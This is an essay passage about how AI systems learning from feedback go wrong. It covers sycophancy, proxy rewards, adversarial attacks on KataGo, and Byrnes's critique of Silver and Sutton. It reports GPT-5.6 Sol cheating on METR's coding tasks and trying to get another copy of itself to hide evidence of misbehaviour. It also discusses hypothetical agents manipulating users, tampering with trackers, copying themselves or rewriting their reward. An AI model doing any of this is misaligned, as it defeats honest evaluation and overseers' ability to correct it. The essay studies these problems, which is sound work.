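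The pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested gave in to users much more often, perhaps because the simulated users in their test followed up with reasons and citations. Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading systems. Developers also often use other AI models to produce preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that neutral data of this kind could make a model more sycophantic, depending on which model had generated it. Models can therefore learn flattery through imitation as well as through training on approval.

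### Scores that stand in for a goal

A measurement can mislead a system even if nobody's opinion is involved. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn partly from its user's resting heart rate, which usually falls as people get fitter. Suppose this were its only signal, and it earned one point for each beat per minute the rate fell over three months. The figures below are invented.

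| Recommendation | Reward | Change in how far the user can run in 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0 m |
| Run three times a week | 5 | +300 m |
| Take a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart | 12 | −50 m |

An agent that had only tried the first two options would learn to recommend running. Once it tried the third, training would favour the drug, and the user would become slightly less fit. So feedback that works for an agent with few options can fail when the agent considers more.

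The developers could add a point for every extra 30 metres the user can run. Running would then earn 15 points and the drug about 10, which would solve the problem. But if a wearable tracker measured the distance, a user who wore it while cycling might seem to have improved by 2 kilometres, which would earn the agent more than 60 points.

A proxy can fail even when nobody cheats. The heart drugs described earlier reduced extra heartbeats, the signal doctors were watching, but more patients died.

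Some models do cheat, however. In June 2026, the research organisation METR reported on its attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The model often exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

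| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success therefore makes the model's time horizon on the same tasks at least 24 times as long. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities and noted that task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

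The report doesn't establish how the model learned to cheat, but outcome training could easily teach it. If honest attempts at a hard task succeed 10% of the time and cheating succeeds 60% of the time, training with a checker that can't distinguish them will make cheating more likely. The feedback would still be grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, since it would come from running the program and observing the result.

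### Go programs that learn from themselves

Feedback can also be completely accurate and still leave a serious error in place. A program that plays Go only against itself gets a correct result from every game, but it learns only from the positions that its own style of play produces.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, solely to beat it, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until the move before the capture.

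| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo plays far better than any person when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer. The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

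KataGo is unlikely to have inherited this mistake from people, who can easily learn to avoid it. Self-play is a more likely explanation. If a type of position comes up once in a million games, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would include only about five examples. Misjudging those positions would hardly affect the program's average results, so training would do little to correct the error.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like these, which almost eliminated the original adversary's wins. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others against new attacks.

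| Defence | Positions searched per move | Best new attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The last row suggests that the usual network design is probably not the cause of the weakness, but it leaves open whether self-play or deep learning in general is responsible. More search helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research group FAR.AI, reports that another attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions and 27% when it searched 65,536.

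Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any particular attack took few resources compared with finding a new one. They think training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The feedback that exposed KataGo's weakness still came from games, but against an opponent that played differently. As with Blondlot's N-rays, it took an outsider to find the mistake.

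### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton recognise that a single fixed signal isn't enough for a general assistant. They propose a reward function, itself a neural network, that combines signals to suit the user's goal. In a simple version for fitness, the reward would be

R = w₁ × (fall in heart rate) + w₂ × (sleep) + w₃ × (steps),

where the agent learns to increase R and the user's feedback adjusts the weights w. If the beta blocker made the user tired, for example, the user could complain and the weight on heart rate would fall.

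In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton think that signs of human concern could change the agent's reward before it went that far. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals, and concede that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

The proposal could correct harms that users notice, but it would not have helped the heart patients, whose tracings looked better. And if the user's satisfaction determines the weights, the system can again learn to flatter the user instead of helping.

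*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that mostly agrees with Silver and Sutton, points out that they don't explain how the reward would adapt or which signal would take priority when two conflict. It adds that misleading feedback could make a flawed reward worse. The post also argues that reducing feedback to a single number loses useful information. A programmer learns only that something is wrong from a failed test, but may learn where from an error message and why from a colleague.

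Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, raises a more serious objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit both levels of the system. It could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, and it could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. He writes that if every combination of a hundred signals rewards some dangerous behaviour, a clever method of choosing among the combinations doesn't help.

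Byrnes also warns that an agent acts on its own learned estimate of which plans are good, and that this estimate can be wrong in new situations. Feedback normally corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function.

The claim that every combination is dangerous rests on examples, not a proof. In the fitness example, combining two signals worked until someone wore the tracker on a bicycle, so the danger depends on how widely the agent searches and how much power it has. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such problems in current systems by trial and error, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the fix and prevent it. In a later article, *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that the problem will be harder to solve in future agents because developers write reward functions in code, not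 in natural language.

He may have been too optimistic about the short term. Replying to a reader of the 2025 article, he said he expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without any new ideas. About a year later, METR found the highest level of cheating it had recorded in any model, in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Byrnes also thinks that when a current language model seems kind, this is some evidence that it is, because it learned its behaviour mostly from people. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would not have that source of kindness. Giving up imitation to avoid human fallacies could therefore also mean losing the kindness that models learn from the same material.

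### Reasoning that people can't check

Silver and Sutton also want agents to discover their own ways of thinking, because they doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. They acknowledge that this may make AI systems harder to interpret.

This may not matter much for a formal proof, because software can check each step even if no mathematician finds the argument natural. It matters more when a score is only a proxy for the goal, because reading the reasoning may be the easiest way to find out how a model got a high score.

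METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and learned from OpenAI about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was fairly easy to see. It gave part of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which could have taught the model to conceal its intentions. METR also warned that if a future model seemed better behaved, it might only have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR writes that it did not change its conclusions in response.)

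It is less clear how much accuracy developers give up by keeping reasoning readable. DeepSeek's more readable R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on one mathematics competition and worse on another, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, where Silver worked, have also seen a danger in effective strategies that people can't understand. Byrnes describes their method, MONA, as an attempt to avoid such strategies. He considers it too restrictive for very capable AI, but agrees that the freedom that makes an agent more capable also makes it less safe.

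A more accurate system can leave people with more errors. Suppose a model with readable reasoning is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch half of those mistakes without rejecting any correct answers, so 50 errors remain. If a second model is wrong in only 60 cases, but reviewers can't follow its reasoning or check its answers any other way, all 60 errors remain.
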